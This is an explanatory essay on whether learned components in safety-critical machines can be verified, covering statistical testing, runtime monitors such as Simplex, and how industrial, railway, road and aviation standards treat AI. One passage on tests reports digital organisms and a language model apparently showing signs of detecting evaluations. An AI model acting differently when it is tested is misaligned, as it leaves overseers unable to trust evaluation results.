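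Waymo's mileage alone can't settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of showing that its cars are no worse. Showing that they have 80% fewer deaths would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without one. If there were a single death, even one caused by another driver, showing that they are no worse would take 435 million miles in total. The national death rate also includes country roads, so it may be the wrong comparison for city taxis.

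An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers. The study examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Austin was an exception to the good results, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). The study includes only about 64 Waymo crashes, so some of the variation between cities may be chance.

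Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore supports letting these cars drive in these cities. It provides little evidence about the same cars on an icy mountain road, or about another company's cars.

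A record of 271 million miles also falls far short of what aviation demands. At an average of 20 miles per hour, which is a guess, it amounts to about 14 million hours. Without a single failure, those hours would support a claim of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. That is about the rate at which human drivers have fatal crashes, and 200 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing can provide much of the justification for a robotaxi because society tolerates so many road deaths.

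### When a clean record misleads

The zero-failure rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose engineers take Pai's network from the first section, which misses the one airport sign in a thousand that has snow on it, and test it on 3,000 signs chosen at random throughout the year. There is a 95% chance that at least one will be snowy and reveal the fault. If they choose all 3,000 in July, the network will get a perfect score. IEC 61508 contains a similar warning about routines that detect broken hardware. If no hardware breaks during the trial, the routine has nothing to detect, so years of trouble-free running aren't evidence that it works.

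Random tests also say very little about adversarial examples, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

Test cases also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can take 300 of the same pedestrian in the same light in ten seconds. Those pictures are closer to one test than to 300, so they don't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, even though there appear to be enough of them. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards document, a program has run 7.5 million times, but its assessors count only 75,000 runs because they estimate that only one in 100 meets the conditions.

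Someone must also notice the failures, and for a pedestrian detector, a person may have to check every result. If that person misses one mistake in every 100, a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 might still be justified, because most failures would be found. But if the labels used to check the results are wrong in the same cases as the network, no amount of testing will reveal those failures. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now about the simulator and the method of judging results.

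Updates are a particular problem for learned systems. Under IEC 61508, operating experience counts only if the software version is identical, but Waymo collected its 271 million miles with many versions. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a strict assessor would stop counting earlier miles after each update.

A large fleet can quickly collect some of the evidence again after an update. Waymo's published mileage grew by about 50 million miles between its June and September reports, or roughly four million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in four million miles, and Waymo's cars have averaged about three. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably know within a week or two of installing it everywhere. But if the update caused one extra death every 50 million miles, the first would happen after about three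 months on average, and the company may have installed another update by then.

Finally, the system has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Ofria's digital organisms didn't, because they evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment. Conventional software can also behave differently in tests, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Language models may now do so without anyone intending it. OpenAI reported in a November 2026 system card, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. More tests of the same kind don't help, but evidence from real use does, if the developers can collect it safely.

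Doubts about these assumptions limit how much confidence any test can give. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the test rig can't detect some type of failure, another billion tests won't remove that 1%. Such doubts are realistic. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough are "so often wrong".

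### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl nevertheless want regulators to certify AI by sampling. In their framework, published in April 2026, a public authority first decides what failure probability is acceptable and under which conditions. The developer then has to show that the system stays within that limit, but doesn't have to reveal how the system works. Anyone can repeat the test. Their approach makes the decision about acceptable risk public, which they say no major regulatory framework for AI currently does.

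The measurement begins with a picture that the network labels correctly. A program makes many small random changes to the picture, such as adding glare or noise, and for each change records the highest score the network gives any wrong label. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and rescales them if they don't. It then uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong label would get a dangerously high score. It repeats this for many pictures in a category, such as "pedestrian", and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, then gives an upper limit on the true average.

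On the small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, which is impressive for measuring ordinary error rates. However, Levy and Perl propose the method for an emergency-braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, where it has serious problems.

The first assumption is that the scores follow a bell curve. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average, and a practical sample will contain no scores that far out. Checking that the middle of the distribution looks normal doesn't show that the far end does. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a small but catastrophic weakness, which could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

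The method also starts only from pictures that the network gets right. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 20, the pictures with those misses never enter the calculation, so the detector could still get an excellent certificate. The target is also a rate per hour, while the method produces a probability per picture. At ten pictures a second, Butler and Finelli's conversion turns 10⁻⁹ per hour into about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per picture.

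Even without that conversion, the required sample is impossibly large. To bring the margin of error down to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

different pictures. The zero-failure rule would need 4.6 billion, which is 500 million times fewer but still far more than anyone could collect and label. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the number in advance, but they don't give it. Their braking example reports no measurements either.

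The proposal is much more workable for modest targets. For a failure probability of 1 in 100 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 pictures, while the zero-failure rule requires only 460. A regulator could keep Levy and Perl's public limit and use the zero-failure rule to check it. The developer would test the system on randomly chosen cases from real use, including those it gets wrong, and nobody would have to assume a bell curve.

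## Can a component that cannot be verified be made safe by what surrounds it?

If neither proof nor testing can show that a learned component is reliable enough, engineers can surround it with something simpler that blocks its dangerous outputs. IEC 61508 includes a version of this called a safety bag. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted describes it as a separate computer, built to a different specification, that continuously monitors the main one. Its only task is to keep the main computer's actions safe, "not necessarily correct". On a saw controlled by a neural network, for example, a safety bag would allow cuts that waste timber but would stop the motor as soon as somebody lifted the cover.

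The main engineering reply to the argument for excluding techniques is that only the parts responsible for safety need properties such as verifiability, which a neural network may lack. The safety bag itself therefore has to meet the required safety integrity level. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, makes a strong version of this claim. It says that the learned component may still behave in surprising ways, but that the architecture ensures this has no effect on safety.

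### How a monitor takes control

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. Sha, one of its inventors, explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They run the fast one inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. The wrapper would also have stopped the evolved sorting program that returned an empty list, because it would have prevented that program from deleting anything.

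Moving machines are harder to make safe because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. A Simplex monitor instead checks whether a simpler fallback controller could still keep the machine safe after the command, and allows the command if so.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car driving towards a wall. At 100 miles per hour and two feet from the wall, the car hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash, so the monitor has to act earlier, while the car can still stop.

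Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. But suppose also that the monitor and brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, and that the learned controller is accelerating at 3 m/s² in the meantime. The car then covers 8.2 metres and reaches 21.2 m/s before it starts to slow down, so it needs

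8.2 + 21.2² / (2 × 8) ≈ 36 metres

If the monitor triggered full braking only 25 metres from the wall, the car would hit the wall at nearly 50 km/h. In this example, the monitored condition is the car's speed and distance from the wall, the switching rule is to take over at 36 metres for this speed, and the fallback controller is full braking.

Fallback controllers can be much cruder than the controllers they back up, or just older. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years.

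If a monitor takes over too early, its users may turn it off. F-16 fighters have a system that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Here the pilot is the unverified component. The system predicts the path of a standard escape, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up, and acts when that path comes too close to the terrain. To set that limit, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In May 2016 the system rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. But Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false takeover would probably make pilots turn the system off.

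Even rare false alarms add up when a monitor checks often. A monitor that checks ten times a second, with a false alarm on one check in a million, will give a false alarm about every 28 hours. If the controller becomes dangerous once in 1,000 hours, there will be 36 unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns this approach into a possible route to approval. ASTM, an American standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard allows designers to put techniques such as machine learning and genetic algorithms under a monitor.

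An input manager first checks the incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values. A safety monitor then compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which designers set inside the limits of safe operation. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor switches control from the learned function to a recovery function, such as an automatic climb. The learned function may regain control later. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, as in the example of the car and the wall.

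Checking the inputs is essential because an automatic intervention can itself be dangerous, as it was when MCAS acted on one bad sensor.

The standard also restricts where the learned function may operate. Designers work out the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it, and the aircraft may use the learned function only in those conditions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom were in the group that revised the standard, explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the learned function would have needed. The strict requirements therefore still apply, but to parts that are easier to verify.

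The standard is partly meant to let makers upgrade the learned function without repeating most of the approval. This would help because retraining a network makes its earlier test record less relevant. But a worse network would still rely more on the monitor, and ASTM warns designers against substituting monitoring for good design.

### What the monitor adds, and what shared failures take away

Suppose a learned controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 10,000. If the two are independent and the fallback always works, the rate of dangerous failures for the whole system is

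10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the whole system meets that level would take 30 million failure-free hours of testing. Testing the parts separately would take only 3,000 failure-free hours for the controller and 30,000 successful trials for the monitor, which makes the approach attractive.

Now suppose that 1% of the controller's failures also defeat the monitor. The rate becomes

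10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is a hundred times worse and falls just short of even SIL 1. Improving the monitor's performance on the other 99% of failures would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failures.

Shared failures are easy to create by accident. The controller and monitor may use the same camera, or their designers may both have assumed a dry road. *Certified Control* and similar designs isolate the monitor for this reason. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the fallback leaves the machine unprotected. To avoid this, Sha proposes building the trusted parts directly into a chip, with no operating system underneath.

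It is very hard to show by testing that shared failures are rare enough. To keep the overall rate near 10⁻⁷ per hour, no more than about one in 10,000 controller failures can be shared. To confirm this, an assessor would need to see the monitor catch about 30,000 real failures in a row. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system. Engineers can produce artificial failures much faster, but then they have to assume that these resemble real ones. Most of the evidence for independence therefore has to come from design features such as separate sensors, computers and power supplies.

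### The safety net for collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance allows a different form of protection, because engineers can find all of a network's mistakes in advance by comparing it with the table it compresses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center published in August 2026, tests this on two simplified open-source systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend.

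The researchers trained 40 small networks for turns and nine for climbs and descents, using the entire table as training data. They wanted the networks to memorise the table, though memorising training examples is normally a fault. They then ran the networks on every situation in the table and stored each mistake, with the right answer, in a table of corrections. In use, the program checks the corrections first and runs a network only if the situation isn't listed there.

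| System | Situations | Networks correct | Size of networks | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined systems give the right answer in every listed situation and take less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop processor. The guarantee of right answers holds for any network, although a terrible one would need a bigger table of corrections.

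However, the memory saving is less impressive than the study's comparison suggests. The study compares its systems with the 4 GiB needed for a table-based version of the real ACAS X, which covers many more situations. For the simplified systems, a plain table storing one byte of advice per situation would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. Each is smaller than the corresponding safety net. The study estimates that a more compact format would reduce the second safety net to about 20 MiB, only modestly smaller than the plain table.

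It is also unclear how well the method would work at full scale. In the turning system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the real system has to handle speeds from zero to about 1,000. The study estimates that each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion situations in the full problem, compared with 53,792 in the experiment. Real aircraft also fly between the points in the table. The program then uses the advice for the nearest point, and the guarantee doesn't establish that this advice is right for the aircraft's actual position.

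The method also needs a complete table of correct answers to start from, so it can't be used for recognising pedestrians.

### Hazards that defeat a monitor

An aircraft in flight can't stop when something goes wrong, as a saw can. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft could fall back to flying in a safe circle, and that a spacecraft could move to a safe orbit. These fallbacks work for a while, although the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. Some machines have no safe state. A ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient, so its fallback has to keep the patient breathing. If only a learned controller can do a job, there may be no simple fallback.

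*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial solution. The fallback can be a neural network that nobody has verified in advance, because the monitor checks its plans during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the monitor needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move and a plan that ends somewhere safe.

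The monitor also has to detect the hazard. Height and speed are easy to measure, but a monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to recognise pedestrians, and the best way to do that is with another neural network. The two networks may well miss the same people, especially if they were trained on similar images. Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, can detect that something is in the road without identifying it. A monitor that relies on them may have to brake for a drifting plastic bag because it cannot tell the bag from a pedestrian.

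*Certified Control* (2021) proposes a compromise for self-driving cars. The main system does the difficult work of perception and has to supply evidence that its next move is safe, such as lidar readings showing that the lane is clear. A monitor only checks this evidence, much as a small program can check a proof that an AI has written. This works best for solid objects. It is less clear what evidence would show that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

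A monitor can enforce only rules that somebody has written down, and a rule like "don't frighten the cyclist" is harder to write as a formula than "stay 30 metres from the other aircraft".

### Self-driving cars: explicit rules or one network?

All three problems arise in self-driving. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. It has to recognise people, and much of good driving is hard to put into rules. Companies disagree about how much of the job to leave to a single network.

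Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, favours separate modules. Some of them are neural networks that work out what is around the car. Others plan its path, subject to explicit rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye's researchers published in 2017. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time, during which the car might still be accelerating at rate a. After that it brakes at rate b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. The formula is the calculation for the wall minus the distance the car in front travels while stopping.

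If both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 39 metres. If worn tyres reduce b to 4, it is 79 metres. The rule is exact, but somebody has to choose the numbers, and very cautious ones would make the car impossible to drive in traffic. The rule also doesn't protect against a vehicle the car hasn't detected.

To reduce that risk, Mobileye has developed one perception system that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. It argues that if their failures are nearly independent, it can test each to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities. This is the same calculation as for the controller and monitor, and shared failures can undermine it too.

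Tesla and the British company Wayve use end-to-end learning, training one network to turn camera images and other data into driving decisions. Supporters argue that dividing the job into modules discards useful information. For example, a perception module may pass on a pedestrian's position and speed but not the fact that she is looking at her phone. They also argue that engineers can never write rules for every odd situation on the road, while a network can keep improving with more data.

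Mobileye's leaders reply that common behavior in the data isn't always correct. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates them may do so too, and engineers can't find a faulty line of code and change it. With modules, they can at least see where an error began. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. It also delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Those findings show that being able to inspect modules is useful, but that having them doesn't make a car safe.

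Real-world evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Wayve has demonstrated its software in many cities, which supports its claim that a learned driver can adapt to new places. But demonstrations with a person ready to take over provide little evidence about rare, fatal mistakes. Most of Tesla's mileage also comes from supervised driving, so its crash figures measure the software and the driver together. In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator began investigating Tesla's software after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Waymo has by far the strongest published record without a driver, but its design combines neural networks with a separate layer that checks the planned path.

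Carmakers can combine approaches, because a monitor can supervise an end-to-end network as easily as any other controller. Nvidia's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, for example, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional driving system that can act as a fallback. Engineers can use the conventional system to enforce rules such as a minimum distance from other vehicles, but it still uses neural networks to recognise those vehicles.

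## Which techniques do safety standards exclude?

Engineers who want to use a learned component, with or without a monitor, usually have to satisfy an assessor who works from a published standard. The most often cited exclusion is in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general industrial standard. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

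IEC 61508-3 lists techniques for each stage of software development and grades each one at every SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. An engineer can still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify the choice during safety planning and get the assessor to agree. Leaving out a highly recommended technique also requires a detailed explanation, according to Omron, which makes industrial controls.

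These grades matter a lot because nobody can generally quantify the design mistakes in software. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508-3 acknowledges this, but lets a company claim the target failure rate for a safety function if it has met all the standard's requirements. A company that departs from the tables weakens that claim and may have to compensate with testing, which could mean 30 million hours without a failure for a continuously running SIL 2 function. An assessor who is unsure about the justification for a departure also has little reason to risk accepting it, so "not recommended" may work as a ban in practice.

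The grade isn't necessarily permanent, though. IEC 61508-7, the part that describes the techniques, also grades programming languages. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the widely used language C appears twice:

| Language | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Recommended | Neutral | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| C with a restricted subset, a coding standard and static analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

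Unrestricted C makes it easy to write past the end of an array and corrupt other data. But engineers have worked out which features to avoid and which automatic checks to run, and with those precautions C gets the top grade even at SIL 4. Machine learning has no equivalent established set of precautions, and much of the recent work on standards is an attempt to write one.

### An entry about expert systems

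The AI entry in IEC 61508-3 covers only "artificial intelligence fault correction", which IEC 61508-7 describes as software that predicts faults from trends, corrects them and helps to supervise the machine. Engineers might derive the software's rules directly from its specifications and check the rules against them. The suggested reading is a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 book on expert systems. Expert systems are programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists, whereas a neural network that learns from examples has no such rules.

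The worry seems to have been partly about correcting faults at all. A note cites a warning elsewhere in the document that a safety system should normally discard faulty data, because only some errors can be corrected properly. For example, if the pressure sensor on a boiler fails, a simple safety system shuts off the burner. A fault-correcting system might estimate the pressure from other readings and keep the boiler running, which is dangerous if the estimate is wrong.

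The IEC 61508-7 entry on the safety bag, the independent monitor described in the previous section, cites only one work, a 1986 paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety. Elektra, an Austrian system for controlling railway points and signals, later used a rule-based expert system as its safety bag.

The entry covers only one use of AI and requires justification for it rather than prohibiting it, so it is not a ban on machine learning. The Analog Devices post treats the entry as guidance on AI in general and gives complexity as one of the main objections. That objection applies to neural networks, probably more than it applied to the expert systems of the 1980s.

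A narrow reading doesn't help makers of neural networks much, because other techniques in the tables don't suit a network. One is to divide a program into modules that each have a single well-defined task, and there is no obvious way to do this with a network's weights. The maker would need to explain why it left out each highly recommended technique, and a long list of explanations may be harder to defend than the use of one technique with a bad grade.

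A network also passes some of the standard's checks too easily. IEC 61508-7 advises programmers to limit interrupts, complicated branching and recursion (functions that call themselves) because they make code hard to test. The code that runs a network needs almost none of these, but the network's complexity is in its weights, which the coding rules don't cover.

### Process plants

IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, is more explicit. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an article from the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes the standard's requirement that a general-purpose programmable safety system that engineers configure in a restricted language "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". Dynamic reconfiguration means moving a system's tasks onto its remaining hardware when a part fails. The 1996 version of ISA 84, an American forerunner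 of the standard, already excluded AI.

The usual reasoning, as Kenexis explains it, is that engineers don't produce AI systematically and people can't understand how it makes decisions, so it is very hard to check that an AI-based safety function does its job. Dynamic reconfiguration can follow simple, readable rules, so this reasoning doesn't explain the objection to it. The problem there is probably that the system may end up in an arrangement nobody has tested.

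The exclusion makes little difference to most plants. A typical safety function closes a valve when the level in a tank passes a limit, and a neural network would do this no better than a comparison of two numbers. But Kenexis expects the standards to change, because traditional sensors can't do some safety jobs. Its example is a car that has to detect a person in the road. The same could apply to a plant operator who wanted cameras to detect workers in a dangerous area.

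### Three classes of AI

The first serious attempt to replace these blanket entries was ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
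- Class III: existing standards aren't enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

The classes apply to parts of a system. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. The trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

The class also depends on the job, because engineers choose the required safety properties case by case. The first section's small network for eight guard switches might well be class I, since a laptop can check all 256 combinations. A network of the same kind that detects hands in camera images might be class III. The report's introduction makes a similar distinction. A model can be transparent and complete enough to meet safety requirements when scientists understand how a function's inputs determine its output, as with a vehicle's stopping distance. But engineers often use AI for functions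 that scientists don't understand this well.

The report then considers what the AI is for, and distinguishes six usage levels. The examples in the last column apply them to a saw:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network stops the blade when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network warns that the brake is wearing out |
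| B1 | Used only to develop a function that makes automated decisions | An AI writes the program that stops the blade |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that makes no automated decisions | An AI writes the program that displays brake warnings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network plans the cuts, and bad plans jam the saw |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer grades the finished planks |

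Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose the saw's guard fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If workers open the cover with the motor running ten times a year, the guard will fail about once a century. But if bad cutting plans cause so many jams that workers open the cover 100 times a year, it will fail about once a decade, even though the guard is unchanged. The first section described the network that plans cuts to save timber as needing none of the guard's properties, but it might need some checks because of this effect.

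Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional measures at levels A to C. For class III at those levels, the report had identified no adequate set of properties and methods when it was published. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and the system may keep learning in use.

The statement about class III is nearly true by definition, because the class consists of the AI for which no adequate methods are known. Its practical effect depends on which models belong in the class, and the report provides a flowchart for deciding this instead of a list. An exclusion therefore ends as soon as somebody finds a method that works. However, two assessors can put the same network in different classes, and its maker will naturally argue for class II. The report also presents the scheme as an example, and as a technical report it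 provides information without imposing requirements.

The scheme seems too strict about AI that engineers use only during development. If a language model is class III, engineers have no accepted way at level B1 to use it to write the program that stops the blade. But if they can prove the program correct, it shouldn't matter what wrote it. The same applies to evolved designs, which would presumably also be level B1. A sensible assessor could avoid the problem by counting the proof as one of the additional methods that make the technology class II.

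### The next edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 is meant to bring these classes into the main standard. The British standards body BSI has published the draft scope of Part 1, which contains the general requirements. The draft covers class I software, and class II software if makers also meet the requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but it doesn't include class III software.

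A note to the draft allows makers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A chip could therefore have a SIL 3 certificate while the class III network running on it has no certificate, and a buyer might easily misunderstand this.

The drafts of the parts don't quite match. The draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, lists all three classes together and mentions TS 22440 only in a note. But the foreword to the 2025 draft limits that part's treatment of AI to references to outside guidance, so the committee probably didn't intend the standard to allow class III.

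The new edition was nearly finished at the end of 2026. The standards catalogue Genorma lists Part 1 as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November. The catalogue's summary of changes for Part 1 keeps the clarification about AI and technology classes but doesn't include the wording of the scope. Voting on Part 3 closed the same day, and its list of technical changes doesn't mention AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

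TS 22440 appears to be further behind. The German standards institute, DIN, says in its project notice *Artificial intelligence* that the first part will contain requirements for using AI within safety functions and for developing those functions with AI. It will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when a vote on it closed in April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

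If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will cover class II software but subject it to requirements that IEC and ISO haven't yet published. Makers of such software would have to wait for those requirements, even if their engineers already had adequate methods. They would still be better off than under the 2010 edition, which has no separate route for class II.

### Railways

EN 50716, Europe's standard for railway software, is harder to read as covering only expert systems, because an entry in its Table A.3 is headed "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The standard is neutral about these techniques for Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, but restricts them for safety functions.

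In April 2026 CENELEC, the European body responsible for the standard, circulated a draft amendment. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue entry with extracts from the draft, gives April 2027 as the planned publication date. The amendment only explains the existing rules, which some users had misunderstood. CENELEC didn't relax the recommendations because it decided that standards for checking AI in safety-critical work were still too immature.

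The draft describes four challenges in using machine learning for safety functions. CENELEC isn't yet confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve them:

1. The training data must be accurate and complete enough that the system is unlikely to meet a situation they don't represent.
2. Engineers must verify the trained software, although they can't see or analyse its structure and so don't know how much their tests cover.
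3. They must confirm that the software has learned the right function, although its main advantage is that it handles cases nobody defined beforehand.
4. Small, deliberate changes to the input can cause errors, and the system may have learned coincidences instead of causes.

The second point fairly describes a large network that processes camera images, but not a small network with a few inputs, whose structure verifiers can analyse.

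However, according to the draft, machine learning is useful where engineers can't fully state the requirements with tools such as truth tables. A proof is least likely to help in those cases, so the second challenge may be easiest to overcome in the systems that need machine learning least.

The third challenge is the specification problem again, so it would remain even with unlimited computing power.

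The amendment's most practical effect would be to limit what the table covers. According to the extracts from iTeh Standards, the table would apply to the architecture of software that runs on the railway, and wouldn't directly cover support tools or the preparation of source code and application data. An engineer could therefore use an AI to write signalling code, sort requirements or choose tests, as long as the project meets the standard's other rules. That would be much more permissive than TR 5469's treatment of class III technology at level B1.

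The other rules could still cause difficulties. Many AI tools run on a supplier's computers and change without notice. If a fault appears in a signalling program ten years after delivery, its engineers may need to rebuild the program exactly as it was. The draft asks users to record the versions of the models and data a tool uses, and to consider keeping local copies in case the supplier withdraws the tool. Also, if the same AI writes the code and the tests, it may misunderstand a requirement the same way both times, and the faulty code will pass the tests.

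### Roads

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle counterpart of IEC 61508, has no entry for AI. The Analog Devices post suggests that carmakers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508, but notes that they already seemed to be using AI widely. The missing entry is weak evidence of an exclusion, because ISO 26262's tables cannot mark a technique "not recommended". Their only grades are highly recommended, recommended, and no recommendation for or against.

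In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki examined less direct ways in which the standard caused problems for machine learning. They pointed out that it assumes engineers can fully specify a component's behaviour, whereas a set of training examples is always incomplete. They also found that many of its software techniques assume a program written as explicit instructions. As a remedy, they suggested basing the requirements on what each technique is meant to achieve, so that developers of learned components could reach the same goal in another way.

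Later standards addressed this gap. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm that can occur when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera and its software fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight. It is one of the few international standards that TR 5469 lists as having AI-related content. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called PAS 8800, is a specification for AI in vehicles. A draft contents list from ISO includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. This approach adds requirements for AI without imposing a general ban.

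The need for machine learning probably matters as much as risk in explaining why road standards are more permissive, since cars aren't obviously less dangerous than chemical plants or trains. A plant can measure pressure, and a signalling system can detect a train electrically on a section of track. A self-driving car has to recognise people, and no hand-written program does that well enough. If railways want driverless trains to detect people on open track, there will be the same pressure for EN 50716 to permit machine learning.

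### Aircraft

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, doesn't exclude machine learning by name. One obstacle to certifying a neural network is traceability, because nobody can link its individual weights to its requirements. Another is structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, the tests have to execute every statement, take every decision both ways, and show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

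Measuring which lines of code the tests reach is a useful check on hand-written code but almost meaningless for a neural network. In hand-written code, a line that no test has reached may contain behaviour that nobody has examined, or it may serve no requirement.

Apart from the loops, the only decision in the code for a layer of ReLU units is whether a unit's sum is negative. A single test input that activates some units but not others will execute every line and both outcomes of this decision, so one test can reach 100% coverage however large the layer is.

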